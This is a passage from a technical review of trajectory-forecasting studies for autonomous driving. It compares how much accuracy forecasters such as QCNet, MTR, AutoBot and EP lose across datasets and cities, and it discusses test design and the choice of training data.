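Most of the contradiction therefore comes from using different bases of comparison, and only QCNet's results still disagree with those of Feng and colleagues when the basis is the same. However, the native comparison has its own bias towards WOMD, because forecasters trained there have more data and, in Yao's tests, a training horizon that matches the scored one. Both advantages widen the gap on WOMD and narrow it on Argoverse 2. The figures are good evidence that WOMD data can replace much of the local data for Argoverse 2, but weaker evidence that a forecaster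 learns more from a WOMD scene than from an Argoverse 2 scene.

### Easier futures, cleaner tracks or unsuitable settings

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse transfer from WOMD but leave controlled tests of both to future work. The first is that their protocol makes WOMD easier by moving difficult manoeuvres into the 5 s history. Their comparison with constant-velocity motion supports the claim that the task became easier but does not show that this causes the poor transfer.

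If WOMD is easier, this could affect the results in two ways. First, it lowers a WOMD-trained forecaster's error on WOMD, which makes the rise on Argoverse 2 look larger. Comparing the forecaster with a native model removes this effect. Second, a forecaster trained mostly on simple futures may learn too little about turning and braking, and the native comparison would still show this as a loss. The first effect is probably larger, because the native comparison reverses the result for three of Yao's four forecasters. The second may still contribute, particularly for QCNet.

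The second explanation is noise. WOMD's tracks are cleaner, so a forecaster moved from WOMD to Argoverse 2 receives noisier input than it was trained on, and one moved the other way receives cleaner input. Yao estimates the typical error at 2.7 cm in WOMD and 6.2 cm in Argoverse 2. These errors are small compared with forecast errors of half a metre or more, but they have a much greater effect on speed. If the errors of two positions 0.1 s apart were independent and 6.2 cm each, the speed computed from them would typically be off by 0.88 m/s. Extending that speed over 4.1 s would add an error of 3.6 m, compared with 1.6 m at WOMD's noise level. Forecasters use many positions, which reduces this error, but one trained on clean tracks may rely too heavily on the last few.

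Noise is therefore a plausible cause of some of the loss, but it does not explain the disagreement between the studies well. Feng and colleagues used tracks from the same two datasets and mostly found a smaller loss in the transfer from WOMD. Their 2 s history leaves more of the difficult motion in WOMD to be predicted, which fits the first explanation better. But the studies differ in too many other ways for this to settle the question.

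Yao later added a third possible explanation. All the forecasters kept training settings chosen for Argoverse 2, which may not suit WOMD. Unsuitable settings should also raise the errors on WOMD itself, yet the forecasters did well there, and EP-Q had a lower minADE₁ than QCNet. This does not rule out the explanation, because settings can still work well on WOMD and raise the errors on another dataset. The choice of designs may also have influenced the results of both studies, since QCNet and Forecast-MAE were developed for Argoverse 2, whereas MTR had won Waymo's challenge.

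Two fairly easy experiments could distinguish between the first two explanations. The first, which needs no new training, would sort the Argoverse 2 test cases by how far the true path departs from constant velocity. If simple training futures are the problem, the gap between the WOMD-trained forecaster and the one trained on Argoverse 2 should be widest for turns and hard braking. The second would add noise to the WOMD tracks until they are as noisy as those in Argoverse 2, then retrain the forecaster on them. If noise is the problem, the loss of accuracy on Argoverse 2 should shrink.

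### RetroMotion on Argoverse 2 and V2X-Seq

*RetroMotion* (2025) introduces a forecaster that first predicts each road user's trajectory separately and then adjusts the forecasts of pairs that interact. The paper trains it on WOMD and tests it, without further training, on Argoverse 2, forecasting 6 s ahead, and on V2X-Seq, forecasting 5 s ahead. V2X-Seq contains recordings from vehicles, roadside equipment and both combined, and the published V2X-Seq scores are averages over these three kinds.

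| Target | Forecaster trained on WOMD | brier-minFDE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | MTR | 3.63 | 3.14 | 44% |
| | Wayformer | 3.60 | 3.14 | 45% |
| | AutoBot | 3.23 | 2.41 | 40% |
| | RetroMotion | 3.51 | 2.84 | 31% |
| V2X-Seq | Wayformer | 2.36 | 1.95 | 34% |
| | RedMotion | 2.32 | 1.90 | 30% |
| | RetroMotion | 2.04 | 1.56 | 21% |

On Argoverse 2, RetroMotion misses fewer vehicles than AutoBot but has a larger average error, which is possible if its misses are further from the true end point. If the forecasts within 2 m of the true end point are off by 0.8 m on average for both models, the misses must average about 7.4 m for RetroMotion and 4.8 m for AutoBot. RetroMotion's miss rate of 31% is also close to the 27% to 30% of Feng and colleagues' native models, although its minFDE is more than a metre higher than theirs. Its loss of accuracy on Argoverse 2 thus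 seems to be concentrated in a minority of vehicles for which all six candidates are badly wrong, and a reliable uncertainty score would help most in those cases.

The comparison on Argoverse 2 is not quite fair. The other three rows are copied from Feng and colleagues, whose forecasters received 2 s of history, while RetroMotion uses 1 s. The shorter history is probably a disadvantage, but it also let RetroMotion train on WOMD from the original moment of prediction, before most of the selected manoeuvres are over.

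On V2X-Seq, RetroMotion's minFDE is 20% lower than Wayformer's. Both forecasters have smaller errors on V2X-Seq than on Argoverse 2, but the forecast horizon is also one second shorter, so the smaller errors do not show that V2X-Seq is more similar to WOMD. *RetroMotion* also reports no results for a model trained on either target dataset, and no WOMD scores in the same metrics, so its results can be used to rank forecasters on a target dataset but not to measure how much accuracy any of them lost.

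### Whether newer forecasters lose less

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, tested two new transfers with the same metrics, six candidates and 6 s horizon as UniTraj. In the first, they trained forecasters on only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan, because nuPlan and nuScenes both cover Boston and Singapore, and tested them on nuScenes. In the second, they trained on a tenth of WOMD's training scenes and tested on nuPlan. Their model combines a neural network with equations for how a vehicle steers and accelerates. The table gives brier-minFDE, averaged over three training runs.

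| Forecaster | nuPlan → nuScenes | WOMD → nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues' model | 2.86 | 2.56 |
| Wayformer | 3.30 | 2.64 |
| AutoBot | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.88 | 2.62 |
| Forecast-MAE | 3.97 | 2.99 |
| SMART | 4.51 | 4.63 |

The new model is 13% better than the best older one on nuScenes and 2% better on nuPlan. The lead on nuPlan is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. In a separate experiment on nuScenes, Zong and colleagues report 2.65 for the same model and set-up, which differs from their other result by 0.20, more than three times the lead on nuPlan.

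Even the larger margin is based on few cases. The nuScenes test set has 150 scenes, and every miss rate in that separate experiment is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests one forecast per scene. With 150 forecasts, a miss rate of 40% has a standard error of four percentage points. The new model's average miss rate was 39.8% and Wayformer's was 46.9%. Testing both forecasters on the same scenes makes the difference more reliable than testing them on separate samples would, but a larger test set is needed to confirm it.

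Newer designs do not always transfer better. SMART, a 2024 design that predicts motion as a sequence of discrete steps, does worse than Wayformer, MTR and AutoBot in both transfers. These scores are not safely comparable with those in Feng and colleagues' matrix, because Zong and colleagues describe the road user to be predicted as the "ego agent", which normally means the recording vehicle, while UniTraj's focal agents are other vehicles that the dataset marks for prediction. Zong and colleagues also trained no native models, so the size of the loss remains unknown.

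*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) offers better evidence of progress. It introduces the forecaster PerReg+ and tests it within UniTraj. In an unfamiliar domain, the model's brier-minFDE is 3.12 without its extra pre-training stage and 2.75 with it. The 3.12 and the three other scores reported with it are identical to those of Feng and colleagues' Wayformer when it moves from WOMD to nuScenes, so this is very probably the same transfer. If it is, the pre-trained model's error on nuScenes is 10% lower than the 3.06 of a Wayformer trained there. It is still well above the 2.27 that MTR reached with all three datasets.

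nuScenes is the easiest target to succeed on, however, because its native models have so little data. From WOMD to Argoverse 2, where the native models are stronger, AutoBot's 3.23 from 2024 is still better than RetroMotion's 3.51, and it remains 29% above AutoBot's native error. The newest zero-shot test, in *MoCAR* (2026), goes from Argoverse 2 to Argoverse 1. Those datasets come from the same company and share Miami and Pittsburgh, so the shift is probably much milder than the one between Argoverse 2 and WOMD.

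## Measuring the loss of accuracy in another city

Comparing cities within one dataset keeps the sensors, tracking software, map conventions and rules for choosing scenes mostly fixed, so geography accounts for more of the loss than it does in a test between datasets. Other differences can remain, since a company may record one city in summer and another in winter, or drive different kinds of route in each.

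### Three cities in nuPlan

Feng and colleagues ran such a test on nuPlan with AutoBot, the smallest of their three forecasters. They drew 10,000 samples each from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, trained a separate model on each city and tested each model on all three. They left out nuPlan's fourth city, Las Vegas. The table gives brier-minFDE, with the native models (those tested on the city they were trained on) in bold. The last column was calculated for this report from the rounded figures.

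| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore | Published average | Average without the home city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | **2.4** | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Boston | 4.1 | **2.2** | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.75 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | **2.1** | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The published averages include the city each model was trained in, so they understate the error in an unfamiliar city. Excluding the home city keeps the order of the three models but widens the gap between first and last from 0.7 to 1.1. These averages are still not quite comparable, because each covers a different pair of cities. Pittsburgh is the hardest city for models trained elsewhere, and it raises the average error of only the Boston and Singapore models. Comparing models trained elsewhere in the same city avoids this problem. The Singapore model is 0.8 worse than the Boston model in Pittsburgh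 and 0.8 worse than the Pittsburgh model in Boston, while the Pittsburgh and Boston models do about equally well in Singapore.

Compared with the native model, the loss ranges from 23% (Pittsburgh to Boston) to 104% (Singapore to Pittsburgh), with a mean of 64%. AutoBot lost about as much between datasets, 31% to 114% with a mean of 56%, when Feng and colleagues limited each dataset to 30,000 training cases. So a change of city alone can reduce accuracy as much as a change of dataset. This doesn't rule out harm from different sensors and maps, because the models in the dataset comparison had three times as many training cases, drawn from several cities, and both advantages probably made them more robust.

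The loss is also too large to come from badly chosen probabilities alone. The Singapore model's brier-minFDE is 2.8 higher in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, and the probability penalty can account for at most 1 of that. On average, its closest candidate must therefore end at least 1.8 m further from the truth in Pittsburgh.

These results come from one small model, small training sets and three cities. A larger forecaster with more data from each city might lose less accuracy. Differences as small as 3.5 against 3.4 in Singapore are not meaningful, given how much AutoBot's native score on nuScenes varied between experiments.

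### Left-hand traffic is only part of the cause

The side of the road a city drives on does not seem to be the main cause of the loss of accuracy. Feng and colleagues write that they expected the Singapore model to do worst, because Singapore is the only one of the three cities that drives on the left. But accuracy also drops between Pittsburgh and Boston, and by different amounts in each direction. The Pittsburgh model's error in Boston is only 0.5 above the native model's, while the Boston model's error in Pittsburgh is 1.7 above the native model's. The Boston model also has a larger error in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4).

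Which side of the road cars drive on probably still matters. The four transfers that change sides have an average error about 1.6 above the native model's, compared with 1.1 for the two that don't. But the errors of those two differ by 1.2, more than twice the difference between the averages. Something about Pittsburgh must be hard to learn from Boston. The irregular street grid and the local custom at left turns could each contribute, but the matrix doesn't show their separate effects.

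Mirroring a city tests the explanation more directly. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) flips the map of Singapore so that traffic keeps to the right, then runs driving policies (models that choose a vehicle's own actions) on it without further training. The success rate improves only marginally. The paper suggests that deeper differences in road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density may be responsible. The result is only indirect evidence here because these policies are not forecasters. But the same test would be easy to do on a forecaster, by mirroring every Singapore track and map left to right and running the Boston model again.

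nuScenes offers a second comparison of Boston and Singapore. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, introduced SHIFT, a forecaster designed to learn traffic rules and give better-calibrated probabilities. It picks from 415 fixed trajectories, using 1 s of history to predict 6 s. The table gives minFDE₁ in metres, averaged over five training runs.

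| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | **9.61** | 10.09 |
| Singapore | 11.21 | **9.45** |

The loss of accuracy against the native model is 17% from Singapore to Boston and 7% in the other direction. Two simpler versions of the forecaster also lose more from Singapore to Boston. These percentages are smaller than AutoBot's, which is about 60%, but they are relative to a much larger error because only the most probable candidate counts. The error increases by 1.6 m from Singapore to Boston and by 0.6 m in the other direction.

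The imbalance may reflect the amount of training data, since 61% of nuScenes scenes come from Boston and 39% from Singapore. In nuPlan, where each city supplied 10,000 samples, AutoBot's error rose by 1.3 in both directions.

### DeepUrban: four sites seen from the air

*DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) presents drone recordings from about 100 m above four sites. Three are in Germany: a junction beside a crowded pedestrian area in Munich, a car park in Sindelfingen and a quieter junction in Stuttgart. The fourth is a four-way junction in San Francisco. Parked vans and other vehicles block much less of the view from above than from a car.

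The forecaster is ScePT, which jointly predicts the motion of small groups of interacting road users. It outputs one candidate forecast for the next 4 s. The table gives its final error in metres for vehicles.

| Trained on | Tested on Munich | Tested on all German sites | Tested on San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| All German sites | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All four sites | – | 0.98 | 0.60 |

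Local data helps most. Adding San Francisco to the training set lowers the error there by 39% and leaves the German result unchanged. Almost all of the benefit is for vehicles, as the error for pedestrians in San Francisco falls only from 0.41 m to 0.38 m. Surprisingly, the model trained on Munich alone does better in San Francisco than the one trained on all three German sites. More varied training data therefore did not guarantee better transfer, though the samples are too small for a firm conclusion. San Francisco has 211 usable scenarios of 20 s, and only a tenth of them, about 21, are used for validation.

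No model was trained on San Francisco alone, so the loss relative to a native model is unknown. The home results probably overstate accuracy, because each site covers only about 150 m of road and consecutive scenarios can overlap by up to 5 s. A random split could therefore put the same few seconds of traffic in both training and validation.

Selzer and Flohr also added their recordings to nuScenes. ScePT's final error for vehicles on nuScenes was 3.00 m after training on nuScenes, 3.05 m after training on Munich alone and 1.67 m after training on both. Adding the other sites brought no further gain. Data from one Munich junction are unlikely to be as useful for forecasting in Boston and Singapore as recordings from those cities, so the model trained on nuScenes alone was probably weak. It had been trained on only 500 scenes, and many kinds of extra data would probably have improved it.

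### Other ways to divide one dataset

Argoverse 2 would allow a broader test, with 30 transfers between pairs of its six cities. Researchers would have to regroup the scenarios by city because the official split is random. *CAMNet* (2025) points out the limitation that all six cities are in one country. The test would therefore not cover left-hand traffic or foreign road design. Shifts already excludes whole cities in other countries from its training data.

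Accuracy may also fall when the road type changes. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing forecasters, takes models trained on Argoverse 2 and tests them on rounD, a dataset of roundabouts. They do much worse than models trained on rounD, but further training on a small part of rounD largely removes the gap. The forecaster FJMP matches Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but does much worse than it on the roundabouts. Both the dataset and the road type change in this test, so the results don't show whether roundabouts alone caused the loss.

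*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) avoids that problem by staying within Argoverse. It sorts the data into groups with a clustering algorithm and tests forecasters on groups they weren't trained on. This is a useful stress test, but it gives a poor estimate of the loss of accuracy in a new city, because clustering separates the data into groups that differ from each other, whereas two cities share many ordinary situations.

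### Holding out a city or holding out its streets

A leave-one-city-out test trains a model on every city but one, tests it on the city left out, and repeats this for each city. Recent work on planners shows two ways this test can mislead.

The held-out city may not be new to the model. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three nuPlan cities at a time and tested it on all four. In Singapore, its largest sideways displacement averaged 5.60 m when the fine-tuning data left Singapore out and between 5.10 m and 5.61 m when they included it. Leaving Singapore out may have made little difference because the planner had already trained on nuPlan before the fine-tuning, and so had probably learned from Singapore anyway. The measure is also unsuitable, because it compares the plan with the direction of the starting lane, not with the true path,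 so a planner that wrongly drives straight on at every turn would get a perfect score.

The other risk is that a model scores well in a city because it has memorised particular streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan for planners that work from sensor data such as camera images, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. When Pittsburgh was removed from training, two planners' scores fell by about 11 points out of 100 on Pittsburgh scenes and by less than one point elsewhere.

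They then divided every city by area, so that models were tested on new streets in cities they had trained in. Trained on this split, the planner DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points lower than its original version in places covered by the original's training drives, but only 0.7 points lower elsewhere. Much of the apparent loss in Pittsburgh may therefore come from not having trained on those particular streets, rather than from the change of city.

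*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) also removed Pittsburgh, but the score of another planner, DrivoR, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. The test included artificial views from positions off the recorded path, where remembering the original drive may help less. DrivoR lost 3.4 points on recorded scenes in Poh and colleagues' split by area, so the choice of test scenes could plausibly explain the disagreement.

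Memorising road layout is less useful to a forecaster that receives a map. Such a forecaster could still identify a junction from the training data by the shape of its lanes and reproduce what drivers did there, even when all coordinates are relative to the focal agent.

### How to design a leave-one-city-out test

1. Divide each city into training streets and test streets before training anything. The split in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps test recordings at least 50 m from all others, and the paper checks that speeds, curves and stops are similar across the sets. A forecaster that sees 100 m of map in every direction needs about 200 m of separation if its training and test maps are not to overlap.
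2. For each city, train one model on the training streets of all cities and another without that city. Give both the same number of cases by drawing more from the remaining cities for the second model. Otherwise the test also measures the effect of having less data. Removing Pittsburgh cost Löwens and colleagues about a fifth of their training set.
3. Keep the held-out city out of every earlier step that learns from data, including pre-training, the construction of fixed candidate trajectories and the choice of training settings.
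4. Test both models on the same cases from the city's test streets, and separately on new recordings from its training streets.
5. Run a constant-velocity forecast on every test set to show how hard each city is.
6. Repeat the training several times, and estimate the statistical uncertainty by resampling whole drives, as Poh and colleagues do. Scenes from one drive share traffic and weather, so they are not independent.

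The fourth step separates the two kinds of familiarity. Suppose the models have these values of minFDE₆ in the held-out city:

| | City's training streets | City's test streets |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the city | 1.20 m | 1.40 m |
| Model trained without the city | 1.70 m | 1.65 m |
| Difference | 0.50 m | 0.25 m |

On the test streets, which neither model was trained on, leaving the city out of the training data increases the forecast error by 0.25 m. Testing only on the training streets would have doubled the apparent loss of accuracy, because one of the models was trained on those streets.

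Results should list each city separately, because thousands of cases from six cities still provide only six examples of a new city. An average can also hide large differences between cities. In nuPlan, the Pittsburgh model's error exceeded the native model's by 23% in Boston and by 67% in Singapore.

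## Reducing the loss through training data and model design

A company entering a new city can reduce the loss of accuracy by choosing better training data or by using a forecaster that depends less on the peculiarities of one dataset. The effect of the data is easier to measure because researchers can change the training set without changing the forecaster's design.

### Equal amounts of data from each dataset

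WOMD was the best source dataset in UniTraj's main experiment, but it was also by far the largest. To separate the effect of size from that of content, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot again on 30,000 randomly chosen cases from each dataset. The table gives brier-minFDE, with the native models in bold.

| Trained on 30,000 cases from | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
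|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | **3.38** | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | **2.90** | 5.07 |
| WOMD | 4.42 | 4.04 | **3.22** |

Feng and colleagues rank the training datasets by each model's average error across all three target datasets, which puts WOMD first, Argoverse 2 second and nuScenes third. Each average includes the model's error on the dataset it was trained on. The order is the same if, for each target, we compare only the two models trained on other datasets. The WOMD model's error is 5% lower than the Argoverse 2 model's on nuScenes, and 10% lower than the nuScenes model's on Argoverse 2. On WOMD, the Argoverse 2 model's error is 26% lower than the nuScenes model's.

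nuScenes is clearly last, but WOMD's lead over Argoverse 2 is less certain. The two can only be compared on nuScenes, where they differ by 0.25, and AutoBot's native score on nuScenes varied by 0.19 between experiments. With the full training sets the difference was 0.62, so more than half of WOMD's lead probably came from its size.

Local data helps far more than either advantage. AutoBot scores 3.23 on Argoverse 2 after training on all 1.8 million WOMD cases, and 2.90 after training on 30,000 cases from Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the corresponding scores are 3.73 and 3.38.

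### Training on all three datasets

A company can also train on several datasets together. Feng and colleagues combined the full training sets of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD, about two million cases in all. The table shows how each forecaster's brier-minFDE changed from the native model to the one trained on all three.

| Forecaster | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.86 → 2.27 | 2.08 → 1.99 | 2.13 → 2.13 |
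| Wayformer | 3.06 → 2.32 | 2.38 → 2.12 | 2.10 → 2.09 |
| AutoBot | 3.36 → 3.07 | 2.51 → 2.54 | 2.47 → 2.47 |

Training on the combined set helps most for the datasets with the smallest training sets of their own. The combined set is 63 times as large as the nuScenes training set and 11 times as large as Argoverse 2's, but only 12% larger than WOMD's. MTR trained on the combined set ranked first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time, with a minADE₅ of 0.96 m against 1.02 m for the next entry.

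AutoBot gains the least from combining datasets, and on Argoverse 2 it doesn't improve at all. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its small size, which may leave it unable to use the extra data. But with only 30,000 cases from each dataset, combining them lowered AutoBot's error by 3% to 4% on every target. Data from elsewhere therefore seems to help even a small forecaster when local data is scarce, although differences this small are within the variation between experiments.

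Combined training took longer, but the models were no less accurate on each dataset than when trained on that dataset alone, apart from a negligible change for AutoBot on Argoverse 2. However, all three test datasets also supplied training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on all three would do on a fourth. Training on two of the datasets and testing on the third would have been closer to what a company faces when it enters a new city. The same limitation applies to Selzer and Flohr's improvement on nuScenes from adding their drone recordings.

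### Is variety the reason?

Feng and colleagues credit WOMD's variety as well as its size. It has more turns than the other two datasets and a higher Kalman difficulty. This is the error, after six seconds, of a Kalman filter that only extends the past motion. For a car that keeps driving straight at 10 m/s, the difficulty is close to zero. If the car brakes and stops after 20 m, the filter places it about 60 m ahead, so the difficulty is 40 m. In WOMD, the share of cases stays steady up to a difficulty of about 50 m, while in the other two datasets it falls sharply. Kalman difficulty grows with speed as well as with the complexity of a manoeuvre, so faster traffic could explain part of the difference.

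If variety in the training data matters, a model trained on the combined data should improve most on the kinds of cases its home dataset lacks. Feng and colleagues sorted the nuScenes test cases by manoeuvre and by difficulty, and compared two versions of MTR on each group. The table gives the brier-minFDE of each version.

| Test cases in nuScenes | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
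|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | +4% |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Difficulty below 30 m | 2.73 | 2.23 | −18% |
| Difficulty 30–50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 | −34% |
| Difficulty 50–100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 | −1% |

The large gains for turns and for cases of medium difficulty fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the combined set has more cases of every kind, and a rare manoeuvre would benefit from the added quantity too. The equal-size experiment is better evidence, but its datasets also differ in their cities, sensors and maps. A direct test would be to draw 30,000 cases from Argoverse 2 with the same mix of manoeuvres and difficulty as WOMD, train a model on them, and check whether it transfers as well as one trained on WOMD.

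The last row matters most for safety. Even with 63 times as much data, MTR hardly improved on the cases where the past motion is most misleading. These cases are rare, so an average score would hide the lack of improvement.

### Predicting which source suits a target

A single ranking of sources assumes that a good source is good for every target. Westny and colleagues instead estimate how well a given source suits a given target, without training a forecaster on either. They work with 24 datasets, recorded from cars, drones and fixed cameras, and proceed as follows:

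1. They convert all the datasets to one format, with ten positions per second.
2. They train one neural network, the embedding model, on all 24 datasets. It condenses each road user's past motion, neighbours and map (where there is one) into 32 numbers. Two further networks use these numbers to reconstruct the past and predict the future, and training minimises the sum of their squared errors. The 32 numbers therefore have to keep the information that forecasting needs.
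3. For each dataset, they average the numbers over the road users in each scene and then over all scenes. They also compute the covariance, which describes how widely the numbers vary, both between scenes and among the road users within a scene.
4. They treat each dataset as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, with that mean and covariance. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each target to each source.
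5. To check the result, they train a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and test it on the other 23. This gives 24 × 23 = 552 transfers, which they score by minADE₆ over 3 s.

For a target T and a source S with means μ and covariances Σ in L dimensions, the KL divergence between two Gaussians is

D(T‖S) = ½ [tr(Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T) + (μ_S − μ_T)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ_S − μ_T) − L + ln(det Σ_S / det Σ_T)]

A low value means that the source covers the target well. The two directions usually differ. For example, suppose two one-dimensional datasets both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the target and 4 for the source. Then D(T‖S) is 0.92, and it rises to 6.11 if the datasets swap roles. The wide dataset contains examples of nearly everything in the narrow one, but the narrow dataset has almost nothing resembling the wide one's outlying cases.

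nuScenes and WOMD have this relation. The divergence is 358 with nuScenes as the target and WOMD as the source, and 36,602 the other way round. The losses in UniTraj have the same asymmetry, although training-set size contributed to it there.

Only the order of the divergence values is informative, and they should not be read as amounts of error. When Westny and colleagues trained another embedding model without WOMD and two other datasets, the same two divergences came out as 134 and 968. The same one was still larger, but the ratio between them fell from about 100 to about 7. The study therefore uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

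Across the 552 transfers, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.81 with forecast error. The ratio of the two datasets' mean speeds, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.62. The Wasserstein distance, which is the same in both directions, had a correlation of only 0.48 on the same embeddings.

The correlation of 0.81 may somewhat overstate how well the measure works. Five of the datasets contain only pedestrians and six cover motorways, so many of the 552 pairs are obvious mismatches that almost any sensible measure would rank at the bottom. The errors are also raw errors on the target, which depend on how hard the target is as well as on how well the source suits it. Westny and colleagues chose the number of dimensions and the covariance estimator partly by the correlation they gave on these same transfers. With other numbers of dimensions, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.78,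 still well above the figure for speed.

A second test avoids the problem of target difficulty. For each of the 24 targets, Westny and colleagues used each of several rules to pick one source, then looked up how well a forecaster trained on that source did on that target.

| Rule for picking the source | Pick was among the three best sources | Average extra minADE₆ compared with the best source |
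|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 83% | 0.10 m |
| Closest mean speed | 38% | 0.34 m |
| Largest dataset | 21% | 0.98 m |
| Random | 13% | 2.59 m |

The KL rule succeeded on 20 of the 24 targets. The five pedestrian datasets are easy targets because they closely resemble one another, but the rule also succeeded on at least 15 of the other 19. Picking the largest dataset, which is WOMD for every target except WOMD itself, succeeded on only 5 of the 24. So although WOMD ranked first among UniTraj's three datasets, it is not the best choice for every kind of traffic.

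In the version of the embedding trained without WOMD, the closest sources to nuScenes are two drone datasets, SIND from China and inD from Germany. These matches are unexpected because researchers who work with car-mounted sensors rarely train on drone recordings.

The method's main limitation for a company entering a new city is that it needs recordings from that city. In the main experiment, the embedding model had trained on every dataset it compared. A version trained without WOMD and two other datasets still placed all three near similar ones, which suggests that a new dataset can be added without retraining. Westny and colleagues did not check the distances from this version against forecast errors. The smallest datasets in the study have about 4,000 cases, and a company with that many local recordings could test its existing forecasters on them instead. The method would save the most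 work when there are many possible source datasets and no forecaster has yet been trained on them.

### Smooth curves instead of lists of points

Part of the loss may arise because forecasters learn details of the recordings themselves, such as tracking noise or the spacing of map points. Yao and colleagues designed EP to filter out such details. It replaces the 50 positions of a 5 s history with a fifth-degree polynomial defined by six control points. It describes lanes with cubic curves and splits long lanes in half until each curve fits its map points to within 0.1 m.

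EP's forecasts are polynomials as well. For each candidate trajectory, the network predicts the position, velocity and acceleration at 3 s and at 6 s. Together with the current position, these give seven conditions for each coordinate, which determine the seven coefficients of a sixth-degree polynomial. Each forecast therefore starts where the track ends and cannot contain jitter. However, EP cannot represent every possible motion.

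EP is less accurate than some other models when tested on the dataset it was trained on. On the official Argoverse 2 test, EP-F, the better EP version there, has a minFDE₆ of 1.53 m, against 1.24 m for QCNet and 1.39 m for Forecast-MAE. But EP is much smaller and faster than QCNet. It has about 345,000 parameters, against 7.6 million, and took 5 ms per scene on a modest graphics card, against 121 ms.

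### Learning equally from every road user

Yao and colleagues also varied how much a forecaster learns from the road users that the dataset does not mark for prediction. Forecast-MAE predicts a single trajectory for each of them and gives their errors less weight. QCNet predicts six candidate trajectories for every road user and weights all errors equally, which provides many more training examples. QCNet's approach should also help with transfer, because each dataset's makers use their own rules to choose which road users to mark, and a forecaster that learns from all of them depends less on those rules.

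EP has three versions, so the two ideas can be compared. The table gives minADE₆ in metres over 4.1 s for forecasters trained on Argoverse 2.

| Forecaster | Learning from other road users | Argoverse 2 (home) | WOMD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | None | 0.444 | 0.661 | 49% |
| QCNet | Equal | 0.400 | 0.516 | 29% |
| Forecast-MAE | None | 0.454 | 0.733 | 61% |
| Forecast-MAE | Side task | 0.423 | 0.718 | 70% |
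| EP | None | 0.483 | 0.626 | 30% |
| EP-F | Side task | 0.476 | 0.608 | 28% |
| EP-Q | Equal | 0.491 | 0.530 | 8% |

The errors on WOMD suggest that equal treatment matters at least as much as polynomials, although the increases in the last column favor polynomials. Among the forecasters that learn only from focal agents, EP's error on WOMD is 5% lower than QCNet's and 15% lower than Forecast-MAE's. Switching to equal treatment lowers QCNet's error on WOMD by 22% and EP's by 15%. With equal treatment, QCNet is slightly more accurate there than EP-Q. EP-Q's increase is small partly because its error at home is the highest in the table. Polynomials help more when only the most probable candidate is scored, and by that measure EP-Q overtook QCNet on WOMD.

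Treating road users equally in training causes little or no loss of accuracy on the dataset used for training. It made QCNet 10% more accurate on Argoverse 2, while EP-Q's error there is 2% higher than that of the version that learns only from focal agents. The QCNet comparison better isolates the effect of equal treatment, because EP-Q also describes each road user in its own coordinate frame.

EP's small size doesn't seem to explain its robustness. Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to about the same number of parameters as EP, and EP still lost less accuracy on WOMD than they did. With six candidates, the reduced QCNet also had larger errors on WOMD than EP, whereas the full-size QCNet did not.

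Equal treatment reduced the error on the target dataset for both designs and in both directions of transfer. In the reverse transfer, from WOMD to Argoverse 2, the published increases imply that minADE₆ on Argoverse 2 fell from about 0.74 m to 0.70 m for QCNet and from about 0.68 m to 0.61 m for EP. Yao and colleagues report these increases relative to the error on WOMD, so a percentage can rise even when the error on Argoverse 2 falls. With equal treatment, EP's increase fell from 84% to 70%, but QCNet's rose from 88% to 102%, which they attribute to the limit they had to place on the number of road users and map elements.

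EP-Q has the lowest error of any WOMD-trained forecaster in the study, at 0.61 m, but this is about 50% higher than the error of a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2. EP-Q's design reduces the loss of accuracy but is far from a substitute for training on local data.

Adding artificial training data can make forecasts in another dataset less accurate. Yao and colleagues mirrored the Argoverse 2 scenes so that left turns became right turns. This lowered EP-F's minFDE₁ on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 m to 2.50 m but raised it on WOMD from 3.45 m to 3.53 m. The differences are small and may be partly chance. Still, mirroring also moves traffic to the left side of the road, which does not help in another dataset from the United States but could help a forecaster trained in Boston and used in Singapore.

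### Predicting the destination first

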